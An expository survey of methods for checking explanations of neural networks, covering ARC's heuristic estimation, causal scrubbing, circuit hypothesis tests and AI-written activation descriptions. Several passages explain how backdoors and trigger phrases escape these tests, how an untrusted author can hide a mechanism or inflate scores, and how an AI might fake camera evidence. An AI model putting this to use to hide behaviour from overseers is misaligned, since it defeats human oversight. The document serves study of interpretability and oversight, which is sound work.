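ARC wants to allow heuristic explanations of neural networks. A heuristic explanation assumes that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and it gives a best estimate instead of a guaranteed limit. Anyone can overturn the estimate by pointing out a relation it left out, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover later.

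Interpretability researchers already reason like this. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and strongly activates a later neuron. Researchers will conclude that the later neuron detects curves too. To prove it, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the effect of the first one, but they assume there is none until somebody finds one.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied the idea to the largest-number model from those proofs. It estimated the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. The analysis roughly follows the proof that guaranteed 95.3%, but it approximates the errors where the proof had to set an upper limit on them. According to ARC, the estimates came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the guarantees did.

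In the compact proofs, a false explanation could only lower the guaranteed accuracy, but a heuristic estimate can be too high as easily as too low. An author can push it either way by mentioning some relations and omitting others, so an overseer who doesn't trust the author needs a way to tell how much an explanation has left out.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's proposed measure is surprise accounting, which counts surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads ten times in a row carries 10 bits. The formula is:

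Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts in it that could have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the overseer knows those facts.

ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates scattered along the connections, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

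- **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
- **The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing it costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. Each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107.25 bits.
- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each half has 15 places where a NOT gate could be. At the eight places next to the inputs, exactly one of the halves has a NOT gate. At the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits more. The two halves now tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 next to the inputs and halves at each of the three layers of gates, because two corresponding gates preserve the disagreement if one is an AND and the other an OR, and remove it if they are the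 same. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is about 107.17 bits.
- **The AND and OR gates follow a pattern.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, a circuit with its inputs negated and its AND and OR gates swapped gives the opposite output. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final OR. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

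An overseer can confirm the last explanation by looking at the final gate and comparing 22 pairs of places, without running the circuit. The advantage grows quickly with the size of the circuit. For a circuit of the same design with 60 inputs, the explanation would take 179 bits, compared with 2⁶⁰ bits for no explanation.

This explanation is also a proof, but a good heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, the best available explanation may treat its output as random. If a model has memorised facts that have nothing in common, a plain list of them can also be a good enough explanation.

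ARC's test for whether a better explanation might exist compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the halves with an OR gate. This construction accounts for all 23 bits, so there should be nothing left to find. Nobody knows the amount of selection this exactly for a trained network.

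The example also shows a difficulty with searching for explanations in small steps. Pointing out the pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit, although the complete explanation depends on it. A search that kept only clear improvements might discard the pattern.

### Searching while the model trains

Writing for ARC in 2022, Christiano argued that a precise definition of an explanation, together with a program to check explanations, would make finding them a well-posed search problem. A well-posed search problem can still be hard, as factoring is, so Christiano compared the difficulty of finding an explanation with the difficulty of finding the model.

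GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Suppose an explanation of why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related needs no more parameters than that. If developers had found the model by trying parameters at random, they could have found the explanation the same way in about the same time. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument applies only if, whenever a small change improves the model, a change of about the same size is enough to update the explanation. Christiano thought that if this worked for a search that tries small random changes, it would plausibly work for gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates which small changes reduce the error.

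Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what a camera will show, in which one neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers could test this by checking whether faces appear on camera when the neuron is active, and whether it tends to be active when they would expect a person to be there. If the neuron does represent a person's presence, it also distinguishes a real person from a camera tampered with to show a face. The hard part is finding the neuron. Christiano called this example a caricature and expected real representations to be far more complicated, but he thought that finding them would still be most of the work.

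An explanation can be larger than what it explains. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules take about 200 bits to state, but a regularity in what happens on the grid may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. In that case, a search limited to explanations no larger than the rules would not find the explanation for the regularity.

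Christiano's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a large regularity only if they often arise by chance from random cells. So a search through random cells that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find gliders. He concluded that finding an explanation might never take much more computation than finding and running the model. He had no proof and no clear counterexample.

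If he is wrong, the problem may extend beyond interpretability. Perhaps no efficient method could learn to distinguish real safety from tampering, even from unlimited correctly labeled examples. In 2026 Christiano still gave less than a 50% chance that explaining what gradient descent finds is not much harder than finding it.

### Backdoors and the training record

ARC wants to build the explanation during training because, as the backdoor theorems show, efficient inspection of a finished network may not reveal a backdoor. A program that follows training could record each piece of structure when it first appears, including any that produces a backdoor, just as someone who watches 83 being multiplied by 97 doesn't need to factor 8,051 to know where it came from.

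ARC hopes that the explanation will include every fact the model learns. If a harmful plan relied on chemistry that the model had learned but no human knew, the explanation would contain that chemistry, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe would rise.

This protects only people who can watch the training and trust the record. It doesn't help a customer who receives finished weights from a stranger, or a developer whose weights an attacker edits afterwards. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, raised the more ordinary possibility that a company keeps building on an old base model whose training nobody followed. He thought that ARC saw this as possibly fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

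### What an explanation can take for granted

Matolcsi left ARC because he doubted that its plan would work, and he published his objections in 2025. Some concern ARC's no-coincidence principle, the belief that any behaviour that looks very unlikely must have a structural reason. According to Matolcsi, ARC believes that the explanation for a mathematical statement is not much longer than the statement itself. He gave as a worrying case the Hadamard conjecture, that a certain kind of grid of 1s and −1s exists in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but neither he nor his colleagues could find a simple argument for it.

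Matolcsi was more worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American history, and an explanation of GPT-2 can only record this as a brute fact about its training text. But if an explanation can include brute facts, one of them might be that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. That would defeat the purpose of the explanation, and he saw no clear way to decide which brute facts to allow.

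Matolcsi also asked how a search would allocate its computation. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory connecting the two. Gravity would explain both, but a search that scored better for finding such connections could use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reached anything to do with deception.

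Another of his examples is food on a shop's shelves, which a customer can explain by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. The same kind of explanation is dangerous when applied to an AI that guards a diamond. "The cameras show the diamond because a competent AI is making sure that they do" is true whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the pictures.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan. It now accepts brute facts only about the data, and expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent, an explanation should let people predict that figure more accurately than they could by playing out games with the same amount of computation. The accepted facts about the data should also be as simple as possible. The fact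 that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano said that ARC no longer expects to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that captures everything training put into the model. The explanation would leave out details with no structure, which an estimator could work out with more computation. He conceded that someone would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to include. He also offered no guarantee about new AI systems that an aligned AI might build.

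These replies deal with the problem of drawing a line, at least for systems like chess programs, by requiring much more of the explanation. Christiano agreed that the plan now looks much more ambitious. The plan's treatment of data also has a gap. ARC considers it safe to learn about the data from samples because nobody has optimised nature to fool people, but it makes an exception for poisoned data. If an attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training text, the link between the phrase and the bad behaviour is as simple a fact as the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The explanation would include that link, but nothing would mark it as suspicious.

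Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and said that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has judged its methods by whether they do at least as well as random sampling. Averaging a model's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01, and the estimated frequency of a behaviour that occurs half the time is typically off by about half a percentage point.

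The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an explanation can always make up for not sampling. Write θ for a model's weights, π for an explanation of it and G for an estimator, which is a program that uses the explanation to answer questions about the model. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that G takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor, and

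average over *c* of [G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − μ(*c*)]² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of σ²(*c*)

Here *c* is a question about the model, μ(*c*) is the correct answer, and σ²(*c*) is the variance of the outputs that sampling would average. Asking many questions prevents cheating, since an explanation for only one could simply state the answer. Because *c* is random and the explanation π has to work for all values of *c*, it must contain something generally useful.

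For example, suppose a network with 100 binary inputs looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. But if an explanation includes the fact that only the first 10 inputs affect the output, the estimator can run the network on all 1,024 combinations of those inputs and get the exact answer.

The principle also requires G to be "mechanistic". ARC has no exact definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would put the share for the whole range at 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50%, because there is no known reason to favour even or odd, and corrects only for the numbers tested, which gives about 50.000002%. If the true share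 were 52%, ARC would expect there to be a reason, and an explanation would have to include it. The rule is meant for models that behave well in every test, since good behaviour on tested inputs would not count as evidence about the rest.

The estimator does not have to verify the explanation. In ARC's example, a training process tries many sets of weights and keeps one that behaves strangely by luck. A program that watches the training can record that this happened but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the record without verifying it. ARC considered a version in which the estimator would not need unverified records, but it would multiply the computation by the size of θ, which is about a trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

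ARC's plan therefore doesn't give an overseer a way to check explanations from an untrusted author. The developers run the program that writes the explanations, and they rely on having designed it well. An overseer could still test an untrusted explanation by choosing random questions after receiving it and comparing the estimator's answers with sampling. This would expose errors about common events, but sampling can't measure the probability of a very rare catastrophe, so the overseer would have nothing to compare the estimator's answer with.

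### Results on random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

The method uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, calculates approximate cumulants for the first layer's activations, uses those to calculate the second layer's, and continues to the output. Tracking more orders takes more computation and gives a better estimate.

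Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network with *n* neurons per layer, the method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*². It covers only polynomial activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their weighted sums).

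They also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and the more common activation function, which turns negative numbers into 0. The method beat sampling across computing budgets that differed by up to a factor of ten million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did for the same accuracy, but often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code.

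The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as *N* samples require, the method sometimes estimated to within 30% probabilities that were 100 times smaller than 1/*N*. If *N* is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million inputs.

But a random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing to explain, and π can be empty. The result is good evidence that an estimator can beat sampling, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can find explanations. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve it. ARC announced a prize pool of at least $100,000.

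Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but there are far too many to track them all. ARC suspects that an explanation could specify which ones the estimator should track, and that a program could update the explanation after each training step. In 2025 ARC made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. But in 2026 it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and it said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

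### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked mostly on the models that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a model means estimating its accuracy mechanistically.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the model |
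|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The 10-parameter model's task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided the possible pairs into six regions, in each of which the model follows a simple linear rule. In four regions the rule always gives the right answer. In the other two, the model compares the numbers with slightly unequal weights, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. From the difference between the weights, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to match that accuracy. The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four regions, and 22 for how nearly equal the weights are in the other two.

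The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the number manageable, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others do the same but leave out a different number. These quantities are useful because a list's second-largest number is the maximum of what remains when the largest is left out. ARC used them to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the researchers couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their own network, and they had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations. So although they understood one way to do the task, they couldn't explain why the trained model gets it right 95.3%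 of the time.

Several readers studied the model. One found that setting every number except the two largest to zero raised its accuracy to 100%, and that removing almost any neuron seriously damaged the model. Another described four neurons with a formula that fitted their activations well. These are real discoveries, but they come from watching the model run, whereas ARC's standard requires people to derive such facts from the weights and turn them into an estimate.

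Christiano said in a discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had already explained the 432-parameter model but were keeping their code private. They reported an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights and exactly the same figure from random sampling.

That agreement is too good, because an estimate from a million inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002, and estimating the accuracy to six decimal places would take tens of billions. An exact match suggests that both figures came from the same sample, in which case the method may have described the model's errors on those inputs without predicting anything. ARC's own challenge includes a better test, which a method that only reproduced one known number would fail. The test adds noise to the model's weights and measures how far the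 method's estimates are from the true accuracy, on average over many altered models.

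## Tests that intervene on the network

Most researchers check an explanation by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, rather than by writing a proof or calculating an estimate from the weights.

The basic technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different run of the network. To test whether an attention head helps GPT-2 small assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", an experimenter runs the model on a similar sentence with other names and saves the head's activation, then runs the original sentence with the saved activation inserted at the same head. If "Mary" is no longer more likely than "John", the prediction depended on information from that head. To test a whole circuit, the experimenter patches everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour remains.

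The result depends on what the experimenter inserts in place of a part's activation. Many researchers have used zeros or the part's average activation, but the method in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the part's activation on another, randomly chosen input. To show why this matters, the appendix gives the example of a model that normally relies on one part but has a backup that takes over when that part outputs zero. An experimenter who sets the part to zero sees almost no change and concludes that the part does nothing. Inserting an activation from another input leaves the backup off, so the model's performance drops.

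### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests all the claims in an explanation together. A researcher draws a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. This explanation implies which differences between inputs should not matter at each part. A program then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation permits.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while the third number and part C don't matter. When the network processes (5, 6, 7), the program may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3, but not with the one from (1, 6, 7). It may replace C's activation with the one from any input.

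The program starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing a random permitted replacement at every step, so a single test can mix activations from many inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should do its task about as well as before. The score is the share of its performance that remains:

score = (L_shuffled − L_swapped) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L stands for loss, a measure of error. L_original is the loss of the untouched network, L_swapped is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when its answers are randomly paired with the wrong inputs. If these losses are 0.1, 0.5 and 2.1, the score is (2.1 − 0.5)/(2.1 − 0.1), or 80%.

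Redwood Research used the method on a two-layer language model with induction heads, which continue repeated text. In the usual account, such a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This account scored only 35%. The researchers then revised it to include more routes by which information could reach the head, and to have the head compare three tokens in a row instead of one, which raised the score to 86%. An overseer would want a check to expose gaps like this in an account that is plausible and that many people believe.

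### A score of 72%

The researchers also tested an explanation of a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks whether the brackets are correctly nested throughout. The explanation scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

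The score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a program could get without reading the string. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.573. On Redwood Research's scale, that program would score about 87%.

The scale is so generous because the network is almost always right and extremely confident. Shuffling its answers turns many of them into confident mistakes, which gives a loss of 4.30, far worse than guessing with no knowledge of the string. One of the researchers acknowledged the problem but still thought the result was meaningful. The swapped network was overconfident, and a simple adjustment to its confidence would probably have lowered the loss greatly.

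A few months after publication, a member of the team wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. The scores can still show which of two equally detailed explanations fits better. But an overseer who plans to accept any explanation that scores above a fixed threshold should first check how a constant guess would score.

### Wrong explanations that score well

An author can get a perfect score by claiming very little. The claim that the whole network computes whether the brackets balance permits only swaps between strings with the same answer, so the loss doesn't change. An explanation that treats every part as important, and every difference between inputs as relevant, permits no swaps. The bracket scores fell as the researchers added detail, so an author who cares only about the score has a reason to stay vague. Redwood Research experimented with penalties for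 explanations that declare more of the network important. An overseer could also decide in advance how much detail to require.

Another team tried causal scrubbing on small programs they had written, so they knew the right explanations. One program added four numbers in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible orders, the test gave a perfect score only to the correct one and to the one that swaps the first two numbers, which leaves every running total the same.

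The test could not distinguish between explanations that permit the same swaps. One program decided which of two positive numbers was larger by comparing their reciprocals. The explanation "it compares the two numbers directly" scored perfectly, although the program never did this. Similarly, "this part sorts a list" fits any sorting method. An explanation has to describe the method's intermediate steps before swaps can test whether the network uses that method.

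Swaps also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data, because both features permit the same swaps. Nor can they reveal a response to something the test data lacks. Suppose a part of a model responds both to greetings and to a secret phrase. If no test input contains the phrase, no swap will contradict the claim that the part detects only greetings.

Errors can also cancel out. The same team considered a program that adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake. Its answers are always off by 2. Suppose an author claims that the last number doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random:

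- In half of the cases, the replacement is the same as the original, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the mistake and gives an error of 0.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation scores 100%. Anyone who looked at individual inputs would see the problem at once.

A false explanation can even make a model look better than it is. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a model must give the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard rounds, it averages 0.25 points per round.

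An author might now claim that the model answers correctly in hard rounds. If the correct answer in a hard round is 1, the test may replace the model's output with its output from any easy round in which it guessed 1. About half of the hard rounds get such a replacement, and each of those rounds earns 10 points. This raises the average to about 2.6 points, more than ten times the true figure.

An overseer might be suspicious of a score far above 100%. But if an explanation leaves out an important mechanism, its author could compensate by adding a false claim that raises the score.

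Something similar happened by accident with the bracket network when the researchers split the input to the third head into four pieces and swapped them independently. This more detailed explanation should have been harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. They decided the gain was not genuine. The original explanation had missed some signals in that input, and mixing pieces from four different strings blurred those signals.

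### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent add details to the explanation in whatever way changes the score most. The program would permit a swap only if both the author's claims and the opponent's allow it. In the guessing game, the opponent could add that the model behaves differently in hard rounds. This would rule out swaps between hard and easy rounds, and the average would fall back to 0.25 points.

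That would not expose the adding program. No matter how the opponent groups the inputs, random swaps within each group still give an average error of 2. To expose the program, the opponent has to choose the individual swaps, as people suggested when discussing the example. An opponent who always replaces the last number with 1 raises the average error to 3. If random answers have an average error of 6, as they did in that experiment, the score falls from 100% to 75%.

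The researchers had once hoped for a program like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. They came to think that no efficient program could reject every false explanation of a network, so they turned to opponents. But they did not know how to combine two explanations that divide the network in incompatible ways, and ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it. They also expected the refined explanations to be too complicated for people to understand.

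An opponent is useful only if it can find what the author left out. Without the attacker's key, no efficient opponent could find the cryptographic backdoors that Christiano and colleagues studied. But when the omission is ordinary, the opponent has an easier job than the author, because it needs to find only one damaging swap, which the overseer can confirm by running the network.

### Tests of published circuits

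Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier research. An ideal circuit would pass three of them:

- **Equivalence.** On random examples of the task, the circuit does better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- **Independence.** After the experimenter disables the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to that of the full model.
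- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit matters more than connections that the experimenter adds at random.

Two of the circuits met the criteria. They came from small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, so their mechanisms were already known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, and none of those passed every test. An induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit that predicts variable names in code documentation passed only the test for minimality. These last two circuits came from very small models.

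The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. The first was the Mary and John circuit, and the second completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the first and about half of those in the second with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

These circuits are still much better than chance, since both matched the model more closely than random circuits that contained 90% of its connections. So they do include parts of the model that contribute, even though they also include unnecessary connections and miss other parts that contribute.

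For the two GPT-2 tasks, patching only the circuit hurt performance more than patching the whole model did. This happened when the inserted activations came from a similar sentence, but not when they were zeros. Researchers commonly test a circuit by disabling it, but this result means that a large drop in performance is weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

A pass can also be weak evidence. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear difference from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass. With too few examples, almost any circuit would pass, so an overseer shouldn't let whoever proposed the circuit decide how many examples to use.

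Wang and colleagues had used their own criteria for the Mary and John circuit. The circuit should perform as well as the model and keep doing so when an experimenter removes the same parts from both, and each of its parts should make a difference in some combination. Niels and Iván, two researchers in a mentoring programme, found toy cases in which these criteria mislead. In one, two useless parts cancel out, like the padding that Hadad and colleagues described. A circuit made up of the one part that does the task and one of the useless parts counts as "incomplete", but removing the useless part makes it "complete". The cancelling pair is clearly unnecessary if the checker treats it as a single part, but each half looks essential if the checker treats it as two. How an author divides up the network can therefore affect the verdict.

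The situation has not changed much since. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers rarely find a circuit that is small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Many explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for as many such explanations as they could find in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1.

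The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right output on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 that fitted each one. This gave 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they replaced an activation with its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and the algorithm still gave the same output. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

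As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the typical number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network had more than one explanation of this kind. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

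XOR has only four inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that the researchers added, so it is not surprising that many explanations fit. Language models have far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of these explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but they think someone would have to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, because several could be equally simple.

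One argument is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results, and physicists don't have to choose between them. Interpretability researchers used this defence when critics showed that some patching experiments could activate pathways that are normally inactive. They replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

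Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, also came to favour practical tests. He still considers the causal scrubbing score the best measure of how much an explanation covers, but he thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model except toy ones. His team gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of its results. He now thinks researchers who use a model's internals should show that doing so helps with some other task, such as detecting when an AI has tampered with measurements.

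The reply is convincing for someone who wants to edit a model or predict its ordinary behaviour, but less convincing for an overseer who doesn't trust the explanation's author. The two formulations of mechanics agree wherever both apply, whereas two circuits that agree on a set of test sentences may disagree on the next one. If thousands of explanations pass, the author can submit one that leaves out the mechanism they want to hide. The overseer needs every explanation that could pass to imply the same answer to the question at stake, such as whether the model has a backdoor, even if the explanations differ in other ways.

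### The random-network control

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the classifier can learn which words go with good reviews. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network represents sentiment. Méloux had earlier reported similar results for circuit searches, and another team had reported them for methods that match algorithms with parts of a network.

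The remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and to take the explanation seriously only if it does clearly better on the trained network. Twenty random copies are enough for a conventional statistical test, because if the method worked no better on trained networks than on random ones, the trained network would come first out of 21 less than 5% of the time. For most methods, this control requires no training. Some versions, such as those that randomise a single block of layers, take no more computation than running the network once.

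Researchers can also test an explanation on partly trained copies of the model. If it fits a copy from early in training as well as it fits the finished model, it probably doesn't explain an ability the model acquired later.

Every check should include this control, though Méloux and colleagues themselves call it a low bar. It shows that the method responds to some structure in the trained network, but a false account of that structure can still score higher on the trained network than on any random copy. Interchange interventions distinguish rival explanations better than removing parts does, but incompatible explanations can still get equally high scores. If the rule for matching activations to steps in the algorithm is allowed to be complicated enough, an explanation can score well even though the network doesn't work that way.

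Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations fit, they want researchers to report all of them. They admit that researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Honest researchers can state their choices and let readers judge, but if the author is untrusted, the overseer should make those choices.

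### Cost and rare inputs

Tests that intervene on a network can take very little compute. For the most detailed explanation of the bracket network, each test mixed activations from up to 51 strings, and the researchers ran 2,000 tests for each version. That is at most about 100,000 runs of a tiny network, and the tests required no trust in whoever proposed the explanation.

Causal scrubbing can require much more computation for more complicated explanations, because it follows every path from the output back to the input separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. It also requires other inputs that share the relevant property. If a claim concerns texts with a particular first name as their 12th, 45th and 317th tokens, the data probably contain only one such text, so there is no other text to swap in.

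The same dependence on data makes these tests weak against backdoors. Suppose part of a network stays inactive until a trigger appears. If the test data contain no trigger, that part has the same activation on every input, so swapping its activations between inputs changes nothing. An author can then call the part unimportant without lowering the explanation's score.

An overseer who suspects a particular trigger can add inputs that contain it and look at their results separately. A few runs will then show whether the explanation accounts for what the model does on those inputs. Without such a suspicion, a high score from an intervention test supports the explanation only for inputs like those in the data, and only at the level of detail its author chose.

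## Experiments with AI descriptions of a model's internal state

Somebody has to propose an explanation of a network before anyone can test it by intervening on the network. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a system that describes a model's internal state and scores its own descriptions without human involvement (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Each description covers a single activation, so it does not explain a mechanism. But a true description of what a model represents at a given moment would save researchers a lot of searching.

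### Rebuilding an activation from words

The system uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. A program saves its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, which asks it to describe what the activation means. It never sees the original text. It writes a few short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
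3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Write *h* for the original activation, *z* for the description and R(*z*) for the rebuilt activation. The loss is

L = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

To calculate it, a program subtracts the two lists of numbers, squares the differences, adds them up, and averages the result over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

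FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.02. If the reconstructor returns (0.65, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.65), each squared error is 0.005, and the FVE is 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returned the average would score 0.

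A verbaliser writes nonsense if it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbaliser earns a higher reward when the reconstruction error is lower, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the verbaliser's latest descriptions. The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

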